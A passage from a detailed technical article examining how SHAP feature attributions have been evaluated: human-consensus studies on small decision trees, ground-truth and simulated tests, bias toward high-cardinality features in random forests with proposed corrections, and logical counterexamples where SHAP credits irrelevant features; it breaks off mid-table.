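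The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values of 30 and 30. A smaller group gave more credit to Fever, the first feature the tree tests, perhaps because they assumed that a tree tests the most important feature first. An even smaller group gave more to Cough, as the Saabas method does by giving 20 to Fever and 40 to Cough.

Lundberg and colleagues ran this study to validate SHAP's division as the most natural one for Model A. The result counts against the Saabas division, but it reveals little about how people arrived at equal shares. To calculate the SHAP values, a participant would need to know that the expected risk is 40 when one symptom is known to be present, which depends on how common the other symptom is. A participant could skip this calculation and still choose equal shares by noticing that the tree requires both symptoms. Someone who didn't understand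 the tree might also answer 30 and 30, since an equal split is the obvious guess when dividing one total between two symptoms.

### Twelve cases and an unused symptom

The 2019 study made correct guesses less likely by adding a third symptom, headache, which none of the models used. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 English speakers in the United States to divide the "blame" for a patient's sickness score among the three symptoms. They did this for three patients under each of four models, all trees with two levels of splits. One patient had only a headache, one had a headache and a cough, and one had all three symptoms. Participants could again enter any numbers, but could not leave the fields blank if the score was above zero.

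In every model, a fever and a cough each add 2 points. Three of the models also add 6 points for certain combinations:

| Model | Neither fever nor cough | One of them | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| OR | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| XOR (one but not both) | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| SUM | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The row for OR differs from the paper's methods section, which awards the 6 points when either symptom is present "but not both". That is the rule for XOR, and the published results show that the wording is a mistake. If OR followed that rule, a patient with both symptoms would score 4, and the results for OR and XOR would be the same. Instead, the Saabas method's error is twice as large for XOR as for OR, as we should expect if OR is an ordinary OR.

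For each of the 12 cases, Lundberg and colleagues took the most popular division as the consensus and treated it as the ground truth. They scored each attribution method by its distance from the consensus:

distance = |φ_fever − h_fever| + |φ_cough − h_cough| + |φ_headache − h_headache|

Here φ is the method's attribution and h is the consensus. A distance of zero means the method gave exactly the most popular answer.

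### The AND case, step by step

To calculate the attributions, Lundberg and colleagues used a healthy population with independent features as the background. We can approximate this by assuming that hardly anyone has a fever or a cough. The expected score is then about 0 before we know anything about the patient. It rises to about 2 if we learn that the patient has one symptom, because the other is probably absent, and to 10 if we learn that the patient has both.

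The first symptom therefore adds 2 points and the second adds 8. SHAP averages the two orders, giving each symptom 5 and the headache nothing, which was also the participants' most popular answer. On a tree that splits on Fever first, the Saabas method gives Fever 2 and Cough 8, so its distance from the consensus is |2 − 5| + |8 − 5| = 6.

In the OR model, the first symptom adds 8 and the second adds 2, so SHAP again gives 5 to each and the Saabas distance is again 6. In the XOR model, the first symptom adds 8 and the second takes away 4. SHAP gives 2 to each, and the Saabas distance is 6 + 6 = 12. The published distances for the patient with all three symptoms are very close to these:

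| Method | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SHAP, background examples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tree SHAP, cover | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Saabas | 5.99 | 5.99 | 11.98 |
| Gain | 9.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 9.90 | 9.88 | 3.94 |
| Random attribution | 13.87 | 10.78 | 8.56 |

Kernel SHAP, a method from 2017, finds Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model. It does as well as Tree SHAP here because three features have only eight subsets. The study therefore tests Shapley values in general and gives no reason to prefer Tree SHAP.

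The two global scores in the table did badly for a reason unrelated to how they rank the symptoms. Any scores for Fever and Cough that add up to 1, even equal ones, would be as far from the consensus as gain is. The consensus assigns 10 points in total in the AND case and 4 in the XOR case, so the distances are 10 − 1 = 9 and 4 − 1 = 3. The average size of the SHAP values did even worse, presumably because most people in a healthy population have no symptoms to receive credit. Neither score is meant to divide one patient's prediction, so these rows shouldn't count as evidence against gain.

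### Only three cases separate SHAP from Saabas

Lundberg and colleagues report that the methods based on Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all 12 cases. Most of the cases were too simple to show a difference between SHAP and Saabas. In four of them the patient has only a headache and the score is 0, so there is no credit to divide. In another four the patient has a cough but no fever, and with a healthy background both methods give the whole score to Cough. The SUM model has no interaction, so when the patient has both fever and cough, each method gives 2 points to each symptom.

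In the remaining three cases, shown in the table, fever and cough are interchangeable. Any rule that gives interchangeable features equal credit, gives unused features none, and divides the whole score must assign them 5 and 5, 5 and 5, and 2 and 2, even if it doesn't average over orderings or satisfy consistency. Dividing the score equally among the symptoms that are present and that the model uses would match the consensus in all 12 cases.

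The results are still useful because they support symmetry, the axiom that Lundberg and Lee left out in 2017. In the AND case, the Fever-first rule gives Fever 2 and Cough 8, as Saabas does here. The most popular answer suggests that most people would probably call that division unfair, even if they had never heard of an axiom.

The studies provide no comparable support for consistency. One could test it by showing the same participants Models A and B and seeing whether they give Cough more credit in Model B. The 2018 study asked only about Model A. Participants in the 2019 study saw several models, but in all the consensus answers the two symptoms share the credit equally when both are present, so these answers can't show how people treat a feature that has become more important than another.

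Model B would also be a harder test of SHAP. A patient with both symptoms scores 90 points more than a patient with neither, and SHAP gives 50 of those points to Cough and 40 to Fever. Participants might reach the same answer by giving Cough the 10 points it earns alone and dividing the other 80 equally. They might instead answer 45 and 45, reasoning that most of the score requires both symptoms. Either answer would be more informative than another equal split between identical features.

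With two features, the Shapley value always gives each feature its separate effect plus half of the interaction. Testing whether people divide more complicated interactions as Shapley does requires at least three features that affect the output. None of the studies includes such a case, because the headache never affects the output and the man who got no questions right adds nothing.

### The experimenters chose the comparison

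SHAP's perfect scores in 2019 also depend on the healthy background. If all four combinations of fever and cough were equally common, the AND model's mean score would be 3.5, leaving 6.5 of the patient's 10 points to explain. Learning of one symptom would raise the expected score to 6, so each symptom would add 2.5 points if learned first and 4 if learned second. SHAP would give each symptom 3.25, while Saabas would give Fever 2.5 and Cough 4.

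Both methods are now 3.5 points from the consensus of 5 and 5. They tie because neither gives any symptom more than 5 points, so each one's distance is the 3.5 points it leaves out. The scoring rule doesn't reflect that SHAP treats the symptoms equally and Saabas doesn't.

An example in SHAP's documentation, *Explaining a simple OR function*, shows the same dependence on the background. Its model outputs 1 for anyone who is young or female. For a young man, with the whole dataset as background, being young gets 0.3761 and not being female gets −0.1268. Added to the mean output of 0.7507, these give 1, the model's output for him. The example then uses a background of only people for whom the output is 0. These people are neither young nor female, so being young must get the full point and not being female must get nothing.

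Lundberg and colleagues had a good reason to choose a healthy background, because people who must divide a whole sickness score are implicitly comparing the patient with someone whose score is 0. In the 2018 study, participants instead heard that the risk started at 20, so they had 60 points to divide rather than 80. The wording of the question supplied the base value in both studies, so we can't infer from the answers which background people would choose if they had to explain a prediction without being given one.

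They also cannot help us choose among the conditional, interventional and path-dependent value functions, which are the same when the features are independent. Repeating the 2018 study with the earlier example of symptoms that tend to occur together would be more revealing. In that example, path-dependent Tree SHAP gives Fever 36 points and Cough 12 if the tree splits on Fever first, while the other two versions give each symptom 24. It is hard to imagine 36 and 12 being the most popular answer, since the rule still treats the symptoms alike. If people did prefer equal shares, the argument from intuition would count against the original Tree SHAP.

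### What the most popular answer hides

A consensus defined as the most popular answer doesn't require a majority. Suppose that 15 of the 33 participants divide the AND score as 5 and 5, 10 give Fever 8 and Cough 2, and 8 give Fever 2 and Cough 8. The consensus is 5 and 5, so SHAP's distance from it is zero, although 18 of them gave a different answer. The average distance to each participant's own answer is about 3.3 for SHAP and 6.4 for Saabas, so SHAP is still closer, but few people would call this perfect agreement.

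These counts are invented, but in 2018 some people did favour Fever while others favoured Cough. The samples are also small. If half of 34 participants give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, even if we treat them as a random sample of the public. The same 33 people answered all 12 cases in 2019, so the cases aren't 12 separate confirmations.

Some online participants misread the task or type numbers carelessly, and a few wild answers could move the mean a long way. The most popular answer is less sensitive to these errors, but it ignores everyone who answered differently. Reporting the full distribution of answers for every case would have dealt with both problems.

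### Why ask about small trees at all?

Lundberg and colleagues note that people can't easily explain most complex models but can explain very simple decision trees. A participant can read a two-level tree and form an opinion without using an attribution method, which gives researchers a human explanation to compare with SHAP's. No such explanation exists for an ensemble of thousands of trees. It is sensible to start with small trees, because if a method gave absurd answers on them, we would have little reason to trust it on models that nobody can read.

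The tree was simple enough for participants to see that the headache was irrelevant and that the other two symptoms had matching roles. People can't see the whole rule in a model with hundreds of correlated measurements, so we can't assume that their intuitions would settle how to divide the credit or that SHAP would match them.

Dividing credit is also different from understanding a division made by software. The participants in these studies knew the rule and produced the numbers themselves, whereas a doctor using a risk model is given the numbers and usually doesn't know the rule. The doctor may take a SHAP value of 5 for a fever to mean that the score would fall by 5 without the fever, but in the AND model it would fall by 8, from 10 to 2. Even a participant who finds 5 and 5 a fair division could draw a false conclusion from the same two numbers on a chart.

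More recent work considers the people who read the explanations. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) looks at healthcare, where needs differ from those in other fields. It notes that attribution methods alone don't account for the human factors in trust, and it treats how comprehensible people find an explanation as a separate measure. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the usual benchmarks for Shapley explanations reflect their usefulness to people in high-stakes settings. It stresses that the choice of background can change the attributions in ways that matter to the people using them.

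A study of competing Shapley formulations, quoted on the research-paper catalogue OpenTrain, had less encouraging results than those of Lundberg and colleagues. It found that standard measures such as sparsity (how few features receive credit) and faithfulness (how well the scores reflect the model's behaviour) were "decoupled from human-perceived clarity and decision utility", so an attribution can score well on them without being clear to readers or helping them decide. The Mechanical Turk studies didn't test whether attributions are clear or useful, because participants only wrote them.

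## Do the attributions find the features that a known model uses?

Researchers can also test attributions without collecting opinions if they know which features should score highly. They can train a model that uses only a few of its inputs, or generate data in which only a few features affect the outcome, and check whether those features get the highest scores. SHAP has done well in most of these tests. But some of these tests hide features in much the same way as SHAP does, and in random forests SHAP can rank a meaningless ID number above features that matter.

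The features a model uses are not always the features that produced the data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) created this mismatch on purpose in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, by adding ten artificial features to their data. Each feature appeared in 10% of the training examples in one class and 20% of those in the other, but in 10% of the test examples in both classes. A random forest can learn to rely on these features even though they are useless for new cases. If it does, an attribution that gives them credit correctly describes the forest, including its error about what really separates the classes.

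### Ten words per review

To test whether explanations match the model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. They limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words an explanation should include. LIME's explanations, which could list ten words, included more than 90% of the words the model used, on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

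A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, worked poorly on the trees because removing a single word often had no effect. For example, if a tree classifies a review as positive when it contains "great" or "superb", deleting one of these words from a review that contains both doesn't change the prediction.

The model defines the right answer, so a missed word is an error in the explanation. But if a tree uses only four words for a review, an explanation can add six irrelevant ones and still get a full score. The score also doesn't depend on how much credit each word gets. If the words a tree uses are those on the review's decision path, the Saabas method would score almost perfectly, because it credits only the features on that path. The test would therefore not detect the uneven credit that led Lundberg and colleagues to reject that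 method.

The result of the LIME test also depends on how widely LIME samples around the case. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a known decision tree divides the data into six regions, each with its own linear rule for the labels. LIME found the three features that the tree splits on, but missed the ones that mattered within each region. When it sampled from a range one-tenth as wide, it found three of these local features. The model had evidently learned them, so LIME first missed them because of its sampling, not because of the model's training.

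### One feature at a time

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction from a tree that used all ten of its input features and one from a tree that used only 3 of 100. They tracked how the estimated importance of a single feature changed as Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling and LIME ran the model more times, with 200 repetitions at each sample size. They did not run a test like the one for LIME, although the second tree would have suited it.

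Kernel SHAP gave accurate estimates with fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling needed, especially with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. This penalty should suit a tree that ignores 97 of its features. LIME's estimates could differ a good deal from the SHAP values.

This experiment measured how quickly the estimates converge to the Shapley value. By that standard, LIME would be wrong even if it identified all three features and ranked them correctly, because its usual weights produce values other than the Shapley values. The results are a good reason for someone who already wants Shapley values to prefer Kernel SHAP to plain sampling.

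### The most negative word in a tweet

In their 2018 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues tested attributions on a model that nobody could read. The model used 50 boosted trees, each up to 30 splits deep, to score the sentiment of tweets about airlines from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They trained it on 11,712 tweets, with 1,686 features representing the words in each tweet.

For each of 2,928 test tweets, Lundberg and colleagues took the feature that each attribution method ranked as lowering the model's score most. They replaced its value with the one from a random training tweet, reran the model and added up the changes in output. Replacing the features identified by SHAP produced the largest total increase.

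All the methods explained the same model, so a poor choice of feature is evidence against the explanation method. But three of the five competitors were global scores, which pick the same feature for every tweet. Gain and permutation importance picked "thank", so the experimenters replaced that feature only in tweets without the word. The new value came from a random tweet, which probably lacked "thank" too, and in that case the replacement changed nothing. The comparison that matters is between SHAP and Saabas, the only other local method.

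The scoring resembles SHAP in one respect and differs from it in another. Drawing a replacement from the training data is how the interventional version of SHAP fills in an unknown feature. But the experiment hides one feature while leaving all the others in place, so it measures

f_x(N) − f_x(N without i),

which is what feature i adds when it comes last. In a Shapley value with M features, this contribution has a weight of only 1/M.

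Suppose a tweet contains "delayed", "cancelled" and "rude". Either of the first two words lowers its score by 0.6, having both lowers it no further, and "rude" lowers it by another 0.2. Compared with a tweet that has none of these words, the Shapley values are −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2. Choosing the word with the most negative SHAP value would mean replacing "delayed" or "cancelled", but replacing only one of them would not change the score, while replacing "rude" would raise it by 0.2. A program that tried replacing each feature in turn would do better on this test, so SHAP was not guaranteed to outperform Saabas. The fact that it did is evidence that SHAP finds influential words, though only for one model and one dataset.

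### Outcomes that depend on age and weight

For the first of three tests in the 2019 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues kept the real features of their mortality dataset but replaced the outcomes with simulated ones. The simulated risk depended only on age and body mass index (BMI):

risk = σ(1.265·age + 0.0233 + (1 − p)(0.388·BMI − 0.325) + p(1.714·BMI² − 1))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and both features are rescaled. The effect of BMI is a straight line when p is 0 and U-shaped when p is 1, with higher risk for both very thin and very heavy people. Lundberg and colleagues created 11 datasets, with p rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fitted a logistic regression and a boosted tree model to each. They added up the sizes of the SHAP values for every feature other than age and BMI.

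For the logistic regression, this total grew as the effect of BMI became more curved. The boosted trees relied only on age and BMI throughout. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that trees can be easier to interpret than linear models, even when both predict equally well.

SHAP correctly credited the other features in the logistic regression. A linear model cannot represent a U-shape, so the regression approximated one using measurements related to age and BMI, which slightly improved its accuracy on new cases. The test uses SHAP to compare two models and does not evaluate SHAP against other explanation methods.

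The conditions also made the trees less likely to split on irrelevant features. The models were trained on the exact simulated probabilities, without the random variation of real deaths, so there were few chance patterns to fit. The training settings also discouraged small leaves and splits with little benefit. Later work on random forests found that noisy outcomes and deep trees can lead to very different results.

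### Two hundred candidates

In another experiment, Lundberg and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 200 independent features, and varied how many features affected the outcome. The relevant features interacted strongly in groups of three, through either their product or their minimum. If k features were relevant, a method's score was the share of them that appeared among the k features it ranked highest.

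Two global scores based on SHAP recovered more of the relevant features than gain and permutation importance did, for single trees and for ensembles of ten, with P-values below 10⁻⁷. The first score averages the sizes of the SHAP values. The second averages SHAP values for the model's loss, which measure how much a feature helps the model predict correctly.

The ground truth here is the process that generated the data, so the model limits how well any explanation can do. If 20 features are relevant and a tree splits on only 12 of them, an attribution can identify the other 8 only by luck. But every method was tested on the same trees, so this limit doesn't explain why SHAP did better.

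The scoring doesn't favour Shapley values either, because it counts correct features without hiding any. This makes the test the fairest of the three from 2019. The choice of data may have helped Shapley values, though. Lundberg and colleagues added the strong interactions to an earlier simulation, and they suggest that permutation importance did worse because it misses such effects. The tiny P-values also make the advantage look larger than it is. With 1,000 paired results, a mean difference of about 0.17 standard deviations is enough to produce a P-value below 10⁻⁷.

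### Twenty-one metrics

The largest test in the 2019 preprint compared eight explanation methods on three types of model, using 21 metrics. Tree SHAP performed best overall on the kidney disease data. It also came first in versions of the test on two simulated datasets with 60 features, one with independent features and one with groups of tightly correlated features.

Three of the metrics (running time, local accuracy and consistency) do not measure whether an attribution finds the right features. Shapley values satisfy local accuracy by definition. Lundberg and colleagues graded consistency from theory, giving the best mark to methods with an exact guarantee. SHAP therefore gets credit on these two metrics for satisfying axioms that its authors chose. The consistency guarantee also doesn't prevent path-dependent SHAP values from falling when a feature's effect on the model grows, as the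 example with two correlated symptoms showed.

The other 18 metrics all work by hiding features. To compute "keep positive", one ranks a patient's features by how much they raise the prediction, keeps the top few and hides the rest. One repeats this for 11 different fractions of features and measures the area under the resulting curve. A good ranking raises the output quickly. "Remove positive" hides the top features first, so a good ranking lowers the output quickly. There are matching metrics for features that lower the prediction and for features with the largest scores of either sign. The experimenters hid features in three ways:

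| Way of hiding a feature | Replacement value | Nearest SHAP counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | The feature's mean | Interventional version, if the model is linear |
| Resample | Values from random training cases, with outputs averaged | Interventional version |
| Impute | An estimate based on correlations with the features kept | Conditional version |

When the experimenters resample, they measure f_x(S), where S is the set of features kept. This is the interventional value function, so SHAP and the metric treat an unknown feature in the same way. A method that handles omitted features differently, such as Eject, starts at a disadvantage.

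Even with a shared value function, the Shapley ranking isn't always the best. Suppose a fever or a cough adds 6 points to a sickness score, having both still adds only 6, and a rash adds 4. For a patient with all three, compared with a healthy person, the Shapley values are 4 for the rash and 3 for each of the others. Keeping the features in that order gives scores of 0, 4, 10 and 10. Keeping the fever first and then the rash gives 0, 6, 10 and 10, which is better. But removing the features in the Shapley order gives 10, 6, 6 and 0, and no other order lowers the score faster.

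The Shapley value averages what a feature adds early and late in the order, so it makes sense that its ranking does reasonably well at both tasks. Part of SHAP's success therefore comes from the method itself. But the metrics can't show which value function is right, because each way of hiding features already assumes one.

Resampling can create impossible patients, such as pregnant men, and a model's output for them may be arbitrary. Imputation is meant to avoid this, but Lundberg and colleagues point out that it favors methods that credit features merely because they are correlated with others. They left out metrics based on retraining the model without certain features, which they considered informative but sometimes misleading.

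Most of the metrics track only the model's output, so a low score reflects a flaw in the explanation. The six metrics for features with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative, track the model's accuracy instead. On these, an attribution can score lower for correctly reporting that the model relies on a feature that makes it less accurate. The summary chart also rescales the results for each metric to run from the worst method to the best, so a trivial lead can look the same as a large one, and it is hard to see how much better SHAP was.

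### Models with the answer built in

One way to separate the model's mistakes from the explanation's is to write the model's rule instead of training it. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates artificial classifiers whose correct explanations are known by design. Because these classifiers are not trained, the comparison cannot be confused by a useless feature picked up in training.

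The designer still has to decide what counts as correct. It is easy to agree on which features the rule uses, but how much credit each one gets depends on a baseline. In the earlier model that adds 10 points for each symptom, SHAP credits 9 points to the fever and 5 to the cough when a patient has both. A designer who expected 10 points for each would count SHAP as wrong because it compares the patient with the average person instead of a healthy one.

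### A passenger's ID number

SHAP does worst in tests on random forests trained on noise. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) describes a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID has no bearing on survival, yet it gets a substantial SHAP score. Shuffling the IDs before training makes little difference.

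Features with many different values have an advantage in the selection of a tree's next split. A feature with two categories offers one way to divide the cases, while one with 20 offers at least 19. An ID number offers a threshold between every two consecutive passengers, and with enough thresholds, one will probably separate survivors from victims by chance.

Suppose four passengers reach a node, and the two with the highest IDs survived. Splitting on ID produces two perfect leaves and raises the output for each survivor from 0.5 to 1. If the tree has no other splits, Tree SHAP gives ID a credit of 0.5. This credit accurately describes the tree, which would predict death if a survivor's ID were low, but it is useless for explaining who survives shipwrecks.

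Small leaves make the problem worse. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves that the largest possible gain categorical noise features can receive in a tree is, on average, at most a constant times d·log(p)/m, where d is the tree's depth, p is the number of features and m is the minimum number of cases in a leaf. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 10 therefore lowers the bound by a factor of ten. The bound applies to gain, but splits on noise also change the model's output, so they affect SHAP values too.

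Loecher measured the bias in a simulation with 120 cases and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no feature affected the outcome, but SHAP and gain both gave higher scores to the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the other, only the feature with two categories mattered, changing the chance of a positive outcome from 35% to 65%. Gain ranked this feature last on average, and SHAP separated it only moderately well from the features that had no effect.

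Loecher's conclusion that SHAP "clearly" violates missingness is wrong. The 2019 version of that axiom requires a zero score only for features that never change the value function, which depends on the trained model. These forests split on the noise features, so those features can change the forests' outputs, and the axiom allows them nonzero scores. Loecher has found a bias in how forests learn. SHAP scores reflect that bias, which misleads anyone who reads them as facts about the data.

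Changing the forest is the more direct remedy. "Honest" trees choose their splits using one part of the data and calculate the value at each node from another. This removes the bias, but the trees predict less well because each step uses less data.

### Correcting the scores

Another approach keeps the forest unchanged and adjusts the scores using out-of-bag cases, which are those left out of a given tree's training. Calculating SHAP values only for these cases is not enough, because the predictions still vary with passenger ID and the ID's values are therefore not zero. But these values no longer have any systematic relation to whether the passenger survived.

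Loecher multiplies each SHAP value by the outcome, which is 1 for survivors and 0 for everyone else, before averaging. The idea comes from an identity between two of the older scores, in which a feature's gain equals the average of its Saabas value times the label over the training cases. In Model A, only patients with both symptoms have a nonzero label, and they make up a quarter of the data. The average is therefore 40 · 80 / 4 = 800 for Cough and 20 · 80 / 4 = 400 for Fever, the same gains as before. When Loecher applied this weighting to SHAP values for out-of-bag passengers, the ID's spurious importance disappeared.

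Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, also proposes a correction for individual explanations. Loecher splits the data in two and trains a forest on each half. Each case in the second half then has two SHAP values for every feature, one from the forest trained on that half and one from the other forest. For each feature j, Loecher fits a straight line that predicts the second value from the first, then multiplies the feature's original SHAP values by the slope, β_j.

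If a feature matters, its effect should be largely the same in the two forests, so the slope should be well above zero rather than close to zero, as expected for noise. In a simulation with 240 cases, the fit explained 91% of the variation for the one relevant feature and at most 5% for the others. A version of the method that takes less computation uses only one forest and compares each tree's training cases with its out-of-bag cases.

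For passenger 42 on the Titanic, the ID originally had the second-largest effect on the predicted chance of survival, and ticket class came fourth. After the correction, the ID contributed almost nothing.

Shrinking the values breaks local accuracy, so Loecher multiplies all of a case's corrected values by a common factor to make them add up to the original total. This doesn't preserve consistency in general, although Loecher says it does, because a feature's score now depends on the credit taken from the others. Suppose age has a SHAP value of 4 and a slope of 1, while ID has a value of 2 and a slope of 0. After rescaling, age gets all 6 points. If another model responds to age in the same way but ID's SHAP value is only 1, age's score falls to 5 even though its marginal contributions are unchanged.

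Rescaling can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose age lowers a prediction by 1 point and ID raises it by 5, for a total of 4. Removing ID's credit leaves −1, so restoring the total requires multiplying by −4, which changes age's score to +4. The shrunken scores are more useful as a global ranking, which was Loecher's main aim, than as an explanation of the forest's prediction for one passenger.

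### A simulation that favours few-valued features

Loecher compared scores more systematically in a simulation with 50 features. The first feature has two possible values, the second has three, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features each have a weak effect on the outcome. A method's result is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen noise feature, so guessing would give 0.5.

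Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 and included a cautious score of their own, which replaces each SHAP value with the smallest absolute value in its range. This penalises features whose credit depends on leaves with few cases.

| Score | Loecher, 1,000 cases | Zhu and colleagues, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag cases only | 0.73 | |
| SHAP, shrunk using two forests | | 0.79 |
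| SHAP, shrunk using out-of-bag cases | | 0.85 |
| SHAP, smallest size in range | | 0.83 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | |
| Gain | 0.10 | |
| Best corrected form of gain | 0.92 | |

SHAP did far better than gain in Loecher's test and about as well as permutation importance. It may have scored higher in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 test because the sample and the leaves were larger. Loecher allowed leaves with a single case, while Zhu and colleagues chose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 cases per leaf.

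The 2026 results give only mixed support to Loecher's correction, since one version did better than plain SHAP and the other did worse. Zhu and colleagues averaged over five repetitions, each with 5 relevant features and 45 noise features, which make 225 pairs of one relevant and one noise feature. The cautious score's lead of 0.01 over plain SHAP is therefore about two pairs per repetition.

The design also makes the best results less impressive, because all the relevant features are among the ten with the fewest values. Ranking the features from fewest values to most, without looking at the outcomes, would score about 0.94, which is higher than every score in the table. A relevant feature would always rank above the 40 noise features outside the first ten, and above each of the five noise features within the first ten half the time, which gives (40 + 2.5)/45. A correction can therefore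 score well here by favouring features with few values, even if it can't identify the relevant ones. Spreading the relevant features across all 50 would be a better test.

### From many explanations to one ranking

Most of these global comparisons rank features by their average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, as does the standard importance chart in the SHAP software. Ignoring the signs makes the noise problem worse. A passenger's ID raises some predictions and lowers others, and these effects would largely cancel in an average of signed values, but they add up when the values are absolute.

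This average loses some of the theoretical guarantees of SHAP values, although the 2019 preprint states that it keeps them. The averages no longer add up to a prediction, and the consistency guarantee applies to signed values, not to their absolute values.

An average also can't distinguish a feature that matters a little for everyone from one that matters a lot for a few people. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) examined this problem with a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average size, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. Yet they were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked.

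Okeson and colleagues suggest looking at several summaries together. The range between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values can reveal rare but large effects. Capital losses ranked eighth by the average size of their SHAP values but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles leaves out these extremes. In a model of mortality, red and white blood cell counts both had a large full range, but only the white cell count ranked highly on the percentile range, so it probably matters for more people than the red cell count does.

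Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used rankings by average size, although some knew of the drawbacks. Seven of the ten then examined a model with the standard ranking alone, and again with three other rankings beside it. The extra rankings made the developers less certain about what the model had learned, which Okeson and colleagues considered an improvement because the standard chart had made them overconfident. One developer looked more closely at diastolic blood pressure after seeing the ranking by how often each feature is in the top three, and found patients with readings below 20, which were probably missing values or typing errors. Several developers worried that they would not have time to compare four rankings in their everyday work.

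## Can SHAP values mislead on a tree small enough to check by hand?

In the tests above, a feature counts as important if the model uses it. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have tested SHAP values against a stricter standard from logic, based on which features determine a particular prediction. They found that, in models with as few as two features, a feature can determine the prediction by itself and still have a SHAP value of zero, while a feature that plays no part in determining it gets all the credit. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) concluded in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that attributions based on exact Shapley values "will almost surely mislead human decision makers in some use cases".

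### What settles a prediction

A sufficient reason is a set of a case's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any value from the set must break this guarantee. The critics call such a set an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant to a prediction if its value is in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

In Model A, when a patient has both fever and cough, the only sufficient reason for the score is the two symptoms together, so both features are relevant. For a patient with a fever and no cough, the missing cough guarantees an output of 0, so fever is irrelevant to that prediction, although the model uses it for other patients.

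Relevance can also be defined through changes to the prediction. A set of features is minimal if altering them can change the prediction but altering only some of them cannot. A feature belongs to a minimal set exactly when it belongs to a sufficient reason, so changing a prediction never requires altering an irrelevant feature.

### A tree with two features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give a counterexample with two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2. We can draw it as a tree that tests x1 first and outputs 3 if x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, the tree tests x2 and outputs 4 if x2 is 1 and 0 if x2 is 0.

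When both features are 1, the output is 3, and x1 = 1 is enough to guarantee it. If we know only the value of x2, the output could still be 3 or 4. The only sufficient reason is therefore x1 = 1, and x2 is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva assume that all combinations of feature values are equally common. If this is also true of the training data, the conditional, interventional and path-dependent value functions agree.

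| Known features | Possible outputs | f_x(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 4, 3, 3 | 2.5 |
| x1 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| x2 | 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The SHAP values are

φ_1 = ½ · [(3 − 2.5) + (3 − 3.5)] = 0

φ_2 = ½ · [(3.5 − 2.5) + (3 − 3)] = 0.5

SHAP gives all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to x1, which determines the prediction. This doesn't violate any axiom, because missingness doesn't imply that a feature with a score of zero has no effect. Learning x1 first raises the expected output by half a point, learning it second lowers it by half a point, and the two effects cancel.

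Suppose x1 is 1 with probability p and x2 is 1 with probability q, independently. The SHAP values become (1 − p)(1 − 2q) for x1 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) for x2. As long as x1 varies at all, its score is zero only if q is exactly one half. The reversed ranking holds over a wider range, because x2's score stays larger in absolute value until q reaches three quarters.

A more serious problem with this example is that Huang and Marques-Silva present 0, 3 and 4 as classes. If the numbers are only names, averaging them makes no sense, and renaming the classes would change the attributions. A practitioner would normally explain the probability of the predicted class, which in this tree is 1 when x1 is 1 and 0 otherwise. The SHAP values are then 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, which removes the conflict.

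So the example needs outputs that are real quantities. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a regression tree of the same shape with outputs of 1, −½ and 1½. When both features are 1, the relevant feature has a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant one has a SHAP value of 0.25.

### When the irrelevant feature scores highest

Models that output only 0 or 1 avoid the trouble with class names, because their mean output is the probability of a 1. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe such a model with four binary features. It outputs 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise.

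When all four features are 1, the output is 0. Knowing that x1, x2 and x3 are 1 guarantees this output. If any of them is unknown, it might be 0, and the output might then be 1. These three features therefore form the only sufficient reason, and x4 is irrelevant.

The first three features play identical roles, so the value function depends only on how many of them we know and on whether we know x4:

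| How many of x1, x2, x3 we know | x4 unknown | x4 known | Rise from learning x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
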